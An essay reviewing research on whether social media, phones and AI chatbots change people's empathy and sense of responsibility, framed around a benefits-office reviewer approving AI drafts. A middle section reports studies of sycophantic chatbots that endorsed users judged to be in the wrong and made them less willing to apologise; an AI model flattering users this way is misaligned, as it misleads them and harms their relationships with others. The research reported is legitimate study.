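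Participants avoided explanations less when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics. This suggests that they cared about discrimination but preferred not to learn of any that would cost them money. A reviewer who gets a bonus for clearing 133 messages a day has a similar reason to read only the summary. If she opens the original message and sees the mention of the fridge, she will have to spend twenty minutes arranging a hardship payment.

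## Has social media reduced empathy?

Billions of people use social media to keep up with one another, and many have used it daily for years, so it is a good place to check whether a technology can slowly wear down empathy. The worry that empathy was declining became famous in 2010, when the University of Michigan announced that college students were "about 40 percent lower in empathy" than students 20 or 30 years earlier. *Empathy*, the report in the university's own University Record, put the biggest drop after 2000 and suggested media exposure as a possible reason.

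### The fall and the recovery

The announcement concerned a paper by Konrath, O'Brien and Hsing (2011), *Changes in dispositional empathy in American college students over time*. They gathered 72 samples of American students, totaling 13,737 people, who had filled in the Interpersonal Reactivity Index between 1979 and 2009, and checked whether average scores changed with the year. On the fitted trend line, concern for others fell from 4.06 to 3.64 and perspective-taking from 3.66 to 3.36. Scores on the other two parts of the index, fantasy and personal distress, did not change significantly.

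Language Log's *Psycho kids today* pointed out that these are falls of about 10% and 8%, far less than 40%. The 40% figure probably comes from the change in students' percentile ranks. The two falls amount to 0.65 and 0.44 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student of 2009 would have ranked at about the 26th percentile for concern among the students of 1979, and at the 33rd for perspective-taking. Compared with the 50th percentile, those are drops of 48% and 34%, an average of 41%. The 40% figure is therefore defensible as a measure of the fall in rank, but it doesn't mean that students felt 40% less empathy for other people.

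It isn't clear that the students felt less. A typical item on the concern scale is "I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me", which is closer to compassion than to sharing a feeling. The perspective-taking items measure inclination, not ability. Students may also have cared just as much as before but become less keen to look caring, a possibility raised on Language Log.

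*Empathy trends in American youth between 1979 and 2018* (Konrath, Breithaupt and colleagues, 2024) extended the series by nine years and found that the decline had reversed, with both concern and perspective-taking rising since 2009. Two nationally representative surveys of young people, one for each trait, showed the same rise. These surveys matter because critics of the first paper had objected that psychology students who take part for course credit aren't a representative sample. By 2018 empathy had almost returned to its 1970s high, according to a press release published by NonProfit PRO. *Is Trait Empathy Still Declining in American College Students?* (Vitaglione and Van Allen, 2024), a study of 178 students, found a continued fall on a cognitive measure and a recovery on an affective one, but its sample is too small to outweigh the national surveys.

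Social media does not explain the timing of the changes in students' empathy scores well. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006 and the first iPhone went on sale in 2007, so most of the 30-year period was over before students could have spent much time on either. Scores then rose during the decade in which social media became part of nearly every student's day, so if it was lowering them, something else was raising them by more.

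### Why a trend can't identify a cause

Concluding that social media made students kinder would be just as hasty. The students of 1979 and 2009 were different people, and colleges had changed whom they admitted, while parents, schools and television had changed too. Konrath and her colleagues tested some explanations for the later rise. Unemployment and other economic conditions didn't appear to matter much, but empathy was higher in years when loneliness was higher. Lonely young people may reach out to others more, or something else may have increased both.

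A trend in empathy scores is weak evidence about the effect of social media, as a comparison with China shows. Liu and Xin (2025), in *Empathy Changes Among Chinese College Students in the Context of Marketization*, combined 89 studies of 48,400 students and found that total empathy fell between 2009 and 2019, with the clearest fall in concern for others. Perspective-taking also fell, but the change was not quite statistically significant. Chinese students were taking up smartphones and social media in those years, as American students were, yet American scores rose.

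Liu and Xin link the Chinese decline to marketization, the country's long move from a planned economy to a market one. Their index of marketization rose over the decade as empathy fell. But smartphone ownership also rose, and almost anything else that grew steadily through the 2010s would show a similar correlation. Even the direction of the trend is uncertain, because an earlier analysis of 18 samples, which they cite, found that empathy rose between 2009 and 2015.

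### Following the same people

Studies that measure each person's social media use avoid some of these problems. Vossen and Valkenburg (2016), in *Do social media foster or curtail adolescents' empathy?*, surveyed 942 Dutch children aged 10 to 14 twice, a year apart. Those who used social media more showed larger gains in both cognitive and affective empathy. The researchers cautioned that theirs was the first study of its kind and that others needed to repeat it, according to Pacific Standard's *Can Facebook Foster Adolescents' Empathy?*.

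Because the study followed the same children, a difference between generations can't explain the result. But popular children may both message more and learn more about feelings because they have more friends, in which case the friendships, rather than the messaging, would explain the result. The study also relied on the children's ratings of their own empathy.

A 2026 meta-analysis from Georgia State University also found a small positive association between social media use and overall empathy, according to *Experts challenge idea that social media harms teen empathy* (2026). It pooled 13 studies of more than 10,000 adolescents, with an average age of about 16. The association doesn't show which came first, and an overall score can hide a gain in one kind of empathy and a loss in the other.

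By contrast, *Empathy, Narcissism, Alexithymia, and Social Media Use* (2022), a study of 1,253 adults in the United States by Martingano and colleagues, found that heavier users had lower empathy, particularly cognitive empathy. The result held for performance tasks as well as questionnaires, so it can't be due only to how people describe themselves. Heavier users also had more trouble identifying their own emotions, which psychologists call alexithymia. People who find feelings hard to read might prefer a screen to a conversation, which would produce the same correlation even if social media didn't reduce empathy.

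Martingano and colleagues doubted that their finding applied to people unlike those in their sample. When they combined it with earlier work, the relationship was negative in the United States but positive in Britain, Spain and the Netherlands. Nationality is unlikely to matter in itself. The studies also differed in their participants' ages, the platforms they used and probably what they did on them.

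Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Martingano describes two ways social media might affect empathy. Time online could replace time with people, so that empathy gets "rusty" from lack of practice, much as Vallor fears for moral skill. Or people could practise empathy on social media and carry what they learn into their offline lives. The first explanation requires that heavy users spend less time with friends. Hales followed 653 teenagers for three years for *Social Media and Teen Self-Esteem* and found that early social media use was not associated with less time with friends. This counts against the idea that social media reduces empathy simply by replacing time together, though an hour with friends may provide less practice if everyone is looking at a phone.

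### A camp without screens

Experiments can test this more directly by taking screens away. The best-known one, *Five days at outdoor education camp without screens improves preteen skills* (Uhls, Michikyan and colleagues, 2014), tested 51 Californian children of about 12 at the start and end of a school trip to a camp that banned phones, televisions and computers. The children lived in cabins, hiked and built emergency shelters together. A comparison group of 54 children from the next year's class at the same school went to lessons as usual and kept their screens. Both groups reported spending about four and a half hours a day outside school texting, watching television and playing video games.

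In one test, the children saw 48 photographs of faces for two seconds each and wrote down whether each person was happy, sad, angry or afraid. In the other, they watched short scenes from school and home life without dialogue and described what each character was feeling.

| Test | Campers, Monday to Friday | Comparison group, Monday to Friday | Difference in improvement (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
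| Errors on faces | 14.02 to 9.41 | 12.24 to 9.81 | 0.33 |
| Emotions identified in videos | 26% to 31% | 28% to 28% | 0.66 |

The campers improved more on both tests, but they had started worse on both. On the face test, they finished with almost the same number of errors as the other children (9.41 and 9.81). They may have caught up because they had more room to improve, or because they took the first test right after getting off a school bus. The video result is more persuasive because the campers overtook the other children, though by only three percentage points.

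If the camp did help, the lack of screens may not have been the reason. Uhls and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of losing screens, being outdoors and living in a group. They think the extra time face to face mattered most, which is plausible, since children who share a cabin for a week get a lot of practice at noticing who is upset. A camp that allowed phones would have been a useful comparison, but the researchers worried that the families who chose one would be too different. The children also took the final test before going home, so nobody knows whether the gain lasted. Both tests measured how well the children recognized emotions, so the children may have become better at seeing that someone was sad without becoming more likely to comfort them.

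### Phones at the table

Other experiments varied only phone use. In *Smartphone use undermines enjoyment of face-to-face social interactions* (Dwyer, Kushlev and Dunn, 2018), more than 300 people ate at a restaurant with friends or family, in groups randomly assigned to keep their phones on the table or put them away. People with phones on the table felt more distracted and enjoyed the company less. In *Smartphones distract parents from cultivating feelings of connection when spending time with their children* (Kushlev and Dunn, 2019), parents visiting a science museum who were assigned to use their phones a lot felt less connected to their children than those assigned to use them little.

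Both experiments found that phones affected how people felt about their time together while the phones were in use. Neither tested whether a distracted father was slower to notice that his daughter was tired or frightened. He probably was, because he was looking at something else, but that would be a lapse of attention, which he could correct by putting the phone away.

Researchers who asked about empathy got less reliable results. In *Can you connect with me now?* (2013), Przybylski and Weinstein had pairs of strangers talk to each other while either a phone or a notebook lay nearby. When the topic was meaningful, people rated their partners as less empathic if the phone was there, although nobody used it. Crowley and colleagues (2018) failed to reproduce the effects of a phone's mere presence. Their result fits the weak evidence for a "brain drain" from nearby phones.

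### Does outrage make people notice more?

Social media also changes which people and events its users see. Feeds tend to show what other users react to, and users react strongly to moral outrage, or anger at someone who seems to have done wrong. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), Brady, Wills and colleagues analysed more than half a million tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Tweets were shared about 20% more for each additional word that was both moral and emotional. Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) later found that this relationship didn't hold consistently in other sets of tweets.

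There is better evidence that platforms reward outrage. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) followed 7,331 Twitter users and found that those who received more likes and shares for an outraged tweet were more likely to express outrage afterwards. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Twitter's algorithm, compared the posts it selected for users with the most recent posts from the accounts they followed. The algorithm selected more political posts that were angry and hostile to the other side, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. In Lumer's *Empathy is on the rise in young people*, the psychiatrist Edward Brodkin complains that companies can tilt social media towards hostility for profit. The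 audit supports his claim about hostility, at least for Twitter.

More outrage could mean more moral attention. Suppose the woman whose electricity ran out posts a photograph of her dark kitchen, with her son's medicine on the counter, next to the chatbot's polite reply. Forty thousand people share it, and by evening their anger has led the benefits office to restore her payment, which the reviewer hadn't done, and to promise a review. The post also makes most of those people think for the first time about what a missed appointment can do to a claimant.

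However, the people who shared the post didn't have to notice the problem, because someone had already identified the victim, named the culprit and passed judgment. The reviewer has to find the problem before anyone is angry about it, and reading many outraged posts may give her no practice at that. It might even teach her to expect serious harm to look serious. The three flat lines the man wrote about the same problem probably wouldn't go viral, so outrage shares the partiality that Bloom objects to in empathy.

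Outrage can also shift attention from the person harmed to the person to blame. In this case, the public might spend the evening demanding the reviewer's dismissal, while others who need the hardship fund still don't know it exists. Sawaoka and Monin (2018), in *The Paradox of Viral Outrage*, found that people approved of a single angry comment on an offensive post, but felt more sympathy for the offender when many people had posted similar comments. A pile-on may therefore leave onlookers thinking about the offender rather than the person harmed.

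Angry feeds may also make people worse at judging what others feel. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility* (2023), Brady and colleagues contacted Twitter users soon after they had posted and asked how outraged they were. Other people then read the posts and consistently thought the writers were angrier than they had reported. Readers who spent more time learning about politics on social media overestimated by more. Misjudging others' anger this way is a failure of cognitive empathy, and unlike most of the evidence on social media, this finding doesn't depend on people's ratings of their own empathy. However, the study can't show that the time online caused the error.

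None of these studies tested whether people who see a lot of outrage become better or worse at noticing harm that nobody has pointed out. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to angry or calm feeds for a month, then count how many hidden needs each person spots in claimants' messages.

### When people leave

The nearest thing to such an experiment is to pay people to stop using social media. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Participants spent more time with friends and family, but also more time watching television alone. Their views on policy became less polarised, but their feelings about the other party did not change significantly. A much larger six-week trial of Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election found effects close to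 zero on both kinds of polarisation.

Feelings about a political party are a poor measure of empathy, since someone can despise a party and still be kind to a neighbour who votes for it. But if feeds were badly damaging how people regard one another, and the damage healed quickly, some improvement should have appeared within six weeks. Both trials could have missed slow damage, or a change that happens only if everyone leaves at once.

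A week off Facebook seems to have left users in Bosnia and Herzegovina with a lower opinion of other ethnic groups than users who stayed on it. Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, randomly assigned users to deactivate their accounts in July 2019, around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. They had expected a break at such a tense time to improve attitudes. The negative effect seemed stronger for people living in areas with little ethnic mixing.

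In a town where nearly everyone belongs to one group, a person may rarely meet anyone from another group except online, so giving up Facebook removes that contact and leaves them with the opinions of family and neighbours. At a restaurant, a phone can distract people from the friend they are with, and on an unfamiliar campus it can replace asking a stranger for directions. An AI summary could similarly have opposite effects on two overseers. The benefits reviewer would lose the claimant's own words, but an operator who approves payments all day and has only seen account numbers might learn from a summary that an account belongs to a woman with a child in hospital.

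## Does using an AI chatbot change how people feel and act towards others?

Unlike a phone or a risk score, a chatbot can write a sympathetic reply. The benefits office's chatbot might begin its draft by saying how worrying it must be to have a child in hospital. The reviewer then doesn't have to find those words, or feel anything that would prompt them. Recent experiments have tested people in roughly her position, so they are more directly relevant to her work than studies of navigation or social media.

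### When people think the AI can do the comforting

In *Go Cry to GPT*, Shastry and Gray (2026) report four preregistered studies of empathy offloading. In Study 1, people who thought AI was more capable of empathy were more willing to leave emotional support to it. In Study 2, portraying AI as more capable of empathy increased offloading.

In Studies 3 and 4, participants became less willing to empathise with someone after learning that the person had already received emotional support from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In Study 3 they also did less to take the person's perspective, and in Study 4 they offered fewer empathic responses. Participants' behaviour changed as well as their ratings, as they asked fewer empathic questions and spent less time comforting others.

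The abstracts do not give the number of participants or the size of the effects, so the drop could be large or slight. They also mention no follow-up test. The results therefore show how people act while they believe an AI can empathise or already has, but not whether they become less empathic in general.

Some of this offloading may be reasonable. If a friend's sister has spent an hour comforting him, he probably needs less comfort from anyone else. Researchers could usefully tell some participants that a person, rather than an AI, had given the support. If these participants held back as much as those told it was an AI, they would be doing so because the friend had already received help, and AI would matter mainly because it can help many people cheaply.

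Even reasonable offloading could be risky in the benefits office. A kind message from the chatbot may calm the claimant, but it doesn't restore her electricity. If the reviewer thinks the chatbot has taken care of the claimant's feelings, she may also stop asking questions, when she might have learned about the fridge by asking how the family is managing. The reviewer could be affected without using the AI herself, since in Studies 3 and 4 it was enough for participants to know that the other person had used it.

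### Copying, editing and writing

In *Do We Feel Less when AI Feels for Us?*, Kuhr and Stavrova (2026) studied people who send an AI's words as their own. They asked 267 adults (average age 45) to respond to four scenarios in which a close friend was in distress. Each participant copied an AI-generated message in one scenario, chose among several in another, edited one in a third, and wrote without help in a fourth. After each message, participants rated their compassion, empathy, mental engagement, closeness to the friend, effort, and confidence in their own ability.

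Copying produced the lowest ratings, and choosing produced only modestly higher ones. Ratings for editing did not differ significantly from those for writing alone. Among the edited messages, more extensive changes were associated with higher compassion, closeness and cognitive empathy.

The conference abstract gives no effect sizes, and the ratings are self-reports. Participants also tried all four formats, so they could easily have guessed that the researchers expected copying to feel colder. Because the ratings came only after each message, writing may have raised compassion rather than copying having lowered it, since someone who has just written three warm sentences may conclude that she feels warm.

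Time spent thinking about the friend could matter too, since copying a message takes a few seconds and writing one takes several minutes. Researchers could test whether composing the words matters in itself by having the copiers spend those minutes reading about the friend's trouble. The finding about heavier editing has a different problem, because participants who already cared more may have made more changes.

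Still, the four formats are fairly close to what overseers do. A reviewer who approves a draft unchanged is copying, and a rater who marks the better of two answers is choosing. The editing result is encouraging because it suggests that an AI draft does no harm if the person reworks it. AI suggestions have even helped peer supporters on a mental health platform write more empathic messages, according to APS's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. But a reviewer's messages go to claimants rather than close friends, and a reviewer with 133 messages to clear has little reason to rework a draft that already sounds kind.

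### An AI that takes the user's side

People also ask chatbots for advice about their quarrels. Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, could then affect how they treat the other person. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how common sycophancy is. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases on average. The models included GPT-4o and others that newer models have since overtaken, so the rate may be different today.

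The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with an AI that either took their side or didn't.

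Participants then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their own behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the sycophantic AI, in points on a seven-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
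| 2a: imagined dispute, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| 2b: imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| 3: live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The live chat is closest to ordinary use and had the smallest effects. Participants who talked to the sycophantic AI felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person. Half of those written after sycophantic replies contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 75% of the others. The letters are better evidence than the ratings, but nobody checked whether participants in the live chat later apologised to anyone.

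Neither the style of the reply nor its supposed source made a significant difference to either rating. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Reminding a reviewer that she is reading an AI's opinion may therefore not protect her from its influence.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery. An AI that disapproves may make people humbler than they would have been with no advice. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but found that people often read them as approval.

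Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain the effect. Participants may have cared about that person as much as before, but had less to remind them of how the quarrel looked from the other side. The problem would then be an omission in the replies rather than a loss of empathy, which the experiments didn't measure. It would also be easier to fix, because an AI could raise the other person's view.

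All of these ratings came soon after a single exchange and concerned the conflict participants had just read about or discussed. They show that the AI changed people's minds about that conflict, but not whether those people would behave worse in the next one.

However, people seem likely to use the sycophantic AI repeatedly, because participants were about 13% more willing to return to it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that, over time, such an AI changes how it feels to deal with other people. The effects were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI. If talking to people comes to feel like harder work, this could strengthen the tendency to avoid empathy that Cameron and colleagues found. This is a guess, because someone can find people tiring and still understand and care about them.

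### Four weeks of personal conversations

For the largest experiment, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to talk to a chatbot of their choice about their personal lives at least once a day for 28 days. A randomly chosen control group carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to a Fortune article, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

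At the end of the four weeks, the people asked to talk to a chatbot were lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group. They also ate dinner alone more often. The paper's abstract doesn't give the size of these differences, and with so many participants even a tiny one would be statistically significant. According to the researchers' analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), 8,000 participants would be enough to detect an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations.

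The trial did not measure empathy. Its *Questionnaire* covers loneliness, mood, satisfaction with relationships, meals alone and meetings with friends or relatives, but not understanding other people, sharing their feelings or helping them. Loneliness is a poor substitute for those measures, since Konrath and colleagues found that empathy among young Americans was higher in years when loneliness was also higher.

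One question does come close to Cheng and colleagues' subject. People who had discussed conflicts with an AI were asked whether it had leaned towards their side or the other person's. According to the analysis plan, an AI that agrees with its user might reinforce grievances and so discourage the user from repairing a relationship. Fréget told Fortune he would imagine something similar happening in some cases, but he did not present it as a finding.

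The chatbot may not be the reason people felt worse. Describing their worries every day for a month may make people dwell on them more, whether they tell a chatbot or write in a diary. The trial had no diary group, but UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports a smaller experiment in which students texted another student, texted a chatbot or kept a journal. After two weeks, only those who had texted another student were less lonely.

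In the same experiment, the chatbot's messages expressed more understanding and care than the human partners' messages did, but students were more likely to respond with understanding and care of their own when texting a person. Students who talk to a chatbot therefore receive plenty of sympathy but give little in return. In Vallor's terms, they get less moral practice than they would from texting a person. The study offers no evidence that the students became less caring towards other people.

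### How to test for an after-effect

None of these experiments took an AI away and then tested how well people understood or noticed someone new. Research on arithmetic and reading provides a good model for such a test. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments, each about 15 minutes long, with 1,222 people in the United States.

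In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems. One group had an AI assistant in a sidebar that had been given the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and both groups worked on the same three new problems alone. They could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues therefore treated skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying, separate from whether they could solve the problem.

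The group that had used the AI solved fewer of the final problems and skipped more, but this may be only because it kept more of its weakest members. Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and someone who was bad at fractions could pass that test by copying from the AI. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 who had the AI.

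The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared and using those scores to decide whom to exclude. It also gave the people who worked alone a sidebar of solutions they had already seen and removed it at the same point as the AI, so both groups lost something from the screen. The third experiment used a similar design for reading comprehension.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI / without AI | Skipped: after AI / without AI | Gap in solving (standard deviations) |
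|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | −0.45 |
| 2: fractions, with the fixes | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7%, not significant | −0.20 |
| 3: reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | −0.42 |

With the fixes, the gap in solving fractions shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The reading result is more relevant to the reviewer, since her job is to read, but it comes from the smallest experiment.

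What people asked the AI for also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with the AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. This group later solved 65% of the problems on their own, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or explanations and 77% for the group without AI. The pattern resembles the difference between copying a message and editing one. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who mainly wanted answers may have been less motivated from the start, even though their scores on the easy problems were similar.

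This after-effect doesn't necessarily mean that anyone lost an ability. People who worked alone had just practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems, while anyone who copied every answer had practised on none. Other people who used the assistant may have been annoyed when it was taken away. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

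Researchers could adapt the design to the benefits office. Reviewers would first read a few messages without help, to measure how well they already notice needs. A random half would then work through 40 messages with AI summaries and drafts, while the rest worked with only a sidebar of general guidance. Both groups would then lose their sidebars and read the same ten new messages, some of which would mention an urgent need in passing.

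The researchers would count the needs each reviewer raised and record how often reviewers approved a reply without reading to the end, the nearest equivalent of pressing "skip". Testing everyone again the next day and a month later would show whether any difference lasted. If the effect were as small as in the second fractions experiment, the study would need about 390 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

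### How long do the changes last?

The best experimental evidence on duration comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services. Most participants used AI chiefly for practical tasks, not for company, so they resemble overseers more than the participants in the French trial do.

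Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and that group saw people in person more often (by 0.18 standard deviations). Time spent working didn't change significantly. Some participants wrote that they had asked relatives, friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to an AI. The students in Kushlev and colleagues' study did much the same when they didn't have their phones.

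Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. But its members also reported using AI less than the others did, so the follow-up doesn't show what happens when people fully return to their old habits. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up. During the experiment, more people dropped out of the one-day group than the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues also recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who rely on it most. Like the French researchers, they did not measure empathy.

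*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year and found that increases in social chatbot use predicted increased loneliness on a single-question measure. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Since nobody assigned people to use chatbots, the study can't show cause in either direction. It too concerned loneliness.

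The evidence on empathy and compassion themselves therefore concerns what happens during use. Kuhr and Stavrova's participants rated their feelings immediately after handling each message, and Shastry and Gray's were responding to what they had just learned about AI. The French trial also fits best here, because its final survey came as the month of daily conversations ended. Cheng and colleagues found an effect that continued after use, but only on the conflict in question. Liu and colleagues found one that carried over to new problems, but in arithmetic and reading. Zhao and colleagues' result lasted the longest of the experimental findings, but it concerns the benefits of a break from AI, and it lasted two weeks, which is well short of a lasting change. No study here shows that using a chatbot makes people less empathic for months or years.

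An effect that lasts only while someone is using AI could still do a lot of damage if that person works with AI all day. The participant who copied one message to an imaginary friend could write the next one herself and feel as much as before, but the reviewer works through AI drafts until she leaves the office. Even if her compassion returned in full every evening, that would not help the people whose messages she had handled that day.

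## Do people feel less responsible when an AI shares the decision?

A reviewer who approves AI drafts all day may stop thinking of the replies as her own. Her felt responsibility, or how much she sees an outcome as her own doing and hers to answer for, could then fall, which might give her less reason to read each message closely. But she might also feel less responsible because she has lost control over what the office sends, in which case the feeling would be accurate.

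### When is someone responsible?

Philosophers usually hold someone morally responsible for a bad outcome only if the person caused or contributed to it and understood the situation well enough to see how to prevent it. The benefits reviewer contributed to the outcome by sending a reply that didn't mention the hardship fund. She arguably understood enough to prevent it, because the dead meter and the medicine were mentioned in the message on her screen. If she had seen only a summary that left them out, she would have a better excuse, though not a complete one if the original message was a click away.

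People can feel too little or too much responsibility for a decision they share with an AI. A reviewer may feel little responsibility for a reply because the AI wrote it, even though she could have changed it. A colleague may lie awake over a payment that the software stopped before he saw the case.

### Six choices or one

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten flights. Thirty seconds into each one, something went wrong, such as bad weather, and an alert sounded for the participant to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on their group, they could select all six actions, or only four, two or one because an AI had greyed out the rest as unsafe.

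In the first nine flights, the AI always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action crashed the drone, so that all participants experienced at least one failure. They then rated their own, the AI's and its developer's responsibility on a seven-point scale.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood the situation less well. Participants with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. An AI can apparently remove several bad options without making people feel much less responsible, as long as they still have a choice.

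Accuracy over the first nine flights followed the same pattern. Only the group with a single action did better than the others, so the AI made the drone safer only when it left the person nothing to decide. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human overseer in such cases. But a real overseer is there for the cases that the AI gets wrong, and the AI in this study made no mistakes in those nine flights, so a person could only make things worse.

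In the tenth flight, participants with six actions felt more responsible than those with one, even though they had no more power to save the drone. They didn't know this, and could reasonably have thought that another button would have worked. Participants with more choice had also crashed more drones through their own mistakes in earlier flights, and may have had those crashes in mind when they answered.

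Faas and colleagues warn that designers might offer overseers pseudo-choices, which look like choices but can't prevent the harm. One pseudo-choice in their own experiment was to reject all the actions, which couldn't rescue the drone. Participants did this in fewer than 2% of decisions. The benefits office could likewise give its reviewer a "Reject" button that sends drafts to a queue nobody reads. She might feel responsible for the replies, and her managers could tell a court that a person had checked them, but the button wouldn't protect the claimants.

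It isn't clear whether participants who felt less responsible blamed the AI instead. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change, but the detailed results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly. The crashes had no real consequences, and the participants were internet users who presumably had little experience with drones. A trained operator who has seen a drone hit someone might feel responsible even with only one action available.

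### Giving the decision away

The drone supervisors lost their choices to the AI, but people also hand choices to AI voluntarily. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 5,639 participants. Each participant could leave a $5 donation with a charity that would give one child a mosquito net, or switch to a $7 donation that would give seven children vitamin A. Both protect young children from conditions that can kill them. The researchers made the donation for one in ten participants.

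Before choosing, some participants could hand the decision to an AI, and others could hand it to another participant, whose own choice the researchers would copy. Anyone who handed it over would never learn which charity got the money. In the second experiment, some participants only had to imagine the donation.

| Experiment | Handed decision to an AI | Handed decision to a person |
|---|---|---|
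| 1: mostly students, real donation | 17.0% | 6.8% |
| 2: German and US samples, real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| 2: German and US samples, imagined donation | 25.9% | 20.7% |

Most people kept the donation decision themselves, but participants were more willing to give it to an AI than to another person. When the donation was real, they became more willing to give the decision to an AI and less willing to give it to a person. Hüholt and Szech suggest that an AI makes it easier to escape the burden of a real decision.

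The responsibility ratings fit this explanation but can't confirm it. In the second experiment, people who handed over the decision scored 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale, and another 0.24 points lower if they gave it to an AI. These scores combine how responsible people felt, how responsible they wanted to be, and how obliged they felt to decide. For felt responsibility alone, the extra drop with an AI was 0.19 points. Participants chose whether to delegate, so those who already felt less responsible may have been more likely to do it.

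There is better evidence that people adjust their opinion of the AI to suit themselves. Among participants who could delegate to an AI, ratings of its ability to make such decisions averaged 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was imagined. Among those who could delegate only to a person, the average was 2.47 either way. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the real donation probably caused the higher ratings. The difference is small, though, and even 2.81 is below the middle of the scale.

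Participants' own explanations give the responsibility theory less support. In the first experiment, 12 of the 27 people who delegated to another person said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Only 13 of the 68 who delegated to an AI gave that reason, while 30 said the AI would make a better decision. Hüholt and Szech suspect the claim about better decisions was partly an excuse, since nobody had told the participants how the AI decided, though some may have sincerely believed it.

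In the second experiment, 41.0% of people who found the decision very difficult delegated it, compared with 16.8% of those who found it very easy. Delegating therefore wasn't simply a sign of not caring, because someone who agonises over one child and seven has noticed what is at stake. The benefits reviewer might likewise see that a case is serious, find it painful, and be relieved that the AI has already drafted an answer.

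An AI can bring relief even when it only gives advice. Schelble and colleagues (2026) found that people making hard ethical decisions felt less stressed and responsible with an AI adviser than with a human one, although they thought the AI performed worse. People may therefore not need to trust an AI to feel this relief. But a human adviser can also add stress, because disagreeing with someone is awkward and the adviser may ask why. The AI may have spared people that discomfort without making them feel less responsible than they would have felt alone.

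Feeling less responsible does not necessarily change what people decide. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff found that advice from an AI and from a person influenced moral decisions to a similar extent. When the two conflicted, people relied on the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed rather than its source.

### What professionals say about themselves

Researchers interviewed 22 professionals in health care and the military for a 2026 study in the journal *AI and Ethics*. According to the newsletter post *AI changes how you think*, the researchers propose that using AI leads to "trait displacement", a shift in a person's empathy, sense of responsibility, critical thinking, tolerance for risk and confidence in their own judgment.

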